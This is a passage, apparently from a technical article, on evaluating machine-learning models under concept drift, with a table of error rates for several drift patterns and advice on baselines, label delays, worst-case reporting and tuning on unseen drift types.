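| Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Jumps to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.076 | 0.50 | 0.176 |
| Climbs steadily to 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| Climbs to 2/3, falls to 1/3, climbs to 1 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.037 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Switches between 0 and 1 every 1,000 readings from reading 2,000 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

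The average error after the jump is less than four times the error on the steady climb, but the worst block is 11 times as bad. An average over a longer run would make the jump look milder still. Wild-Time reports both the average and the worst case, and the two can rank methods differently. On Yearbook, weight averaging had the highest average accuracy, but simple updating did better in the worst year, with 69.6% against 67.9%.

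The last row is the only one with drift in which the unchanged model beats the retrained one. The switches coincide with the retraining dates, so each new model learns the state that has just ended. Late labels reduce the error only because the labels from two blocks ago happen to match the present state. If the switches came halfway between retraining dates, starting at reading 2,500, the retrained model's error with prompt labels would be 0.23 instead of 0.80. A test should therefore repeat each stream with random starting times and several cycle lengths, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky or unlucky schedule.

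A robustness test should include a stream without drift, because it is the only one in which every alarm is false and any loss of accuracy comes from adaptation itself. For a model that learns from its own predictions, this stream should be as long as the longest drifting stream, because errors can build up over time even when the distribution stays the same.

Every comparison should include a model that is never updated and one that is retrained on a regular schedule. The model that is never updated shows how much harm the drift does. A method that retrains when a detector signals drift should get no more labels or updates than the scheduled one, and if it gets fewer, testers should report how many fewer. Both methods should receive labels after a realistic delay.

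Researchers also need to test a method's settings on kinds of drift they didn't use to choose them, because a hospital or a bank has to choose its settings before it knows which kind of change will come next. They can tune the method on jumps and steady climbs, for example, and test it on detours and recurring changes. Cerqueira and colleagues similarly tuned each detector on datasets other than the one they tested it on.
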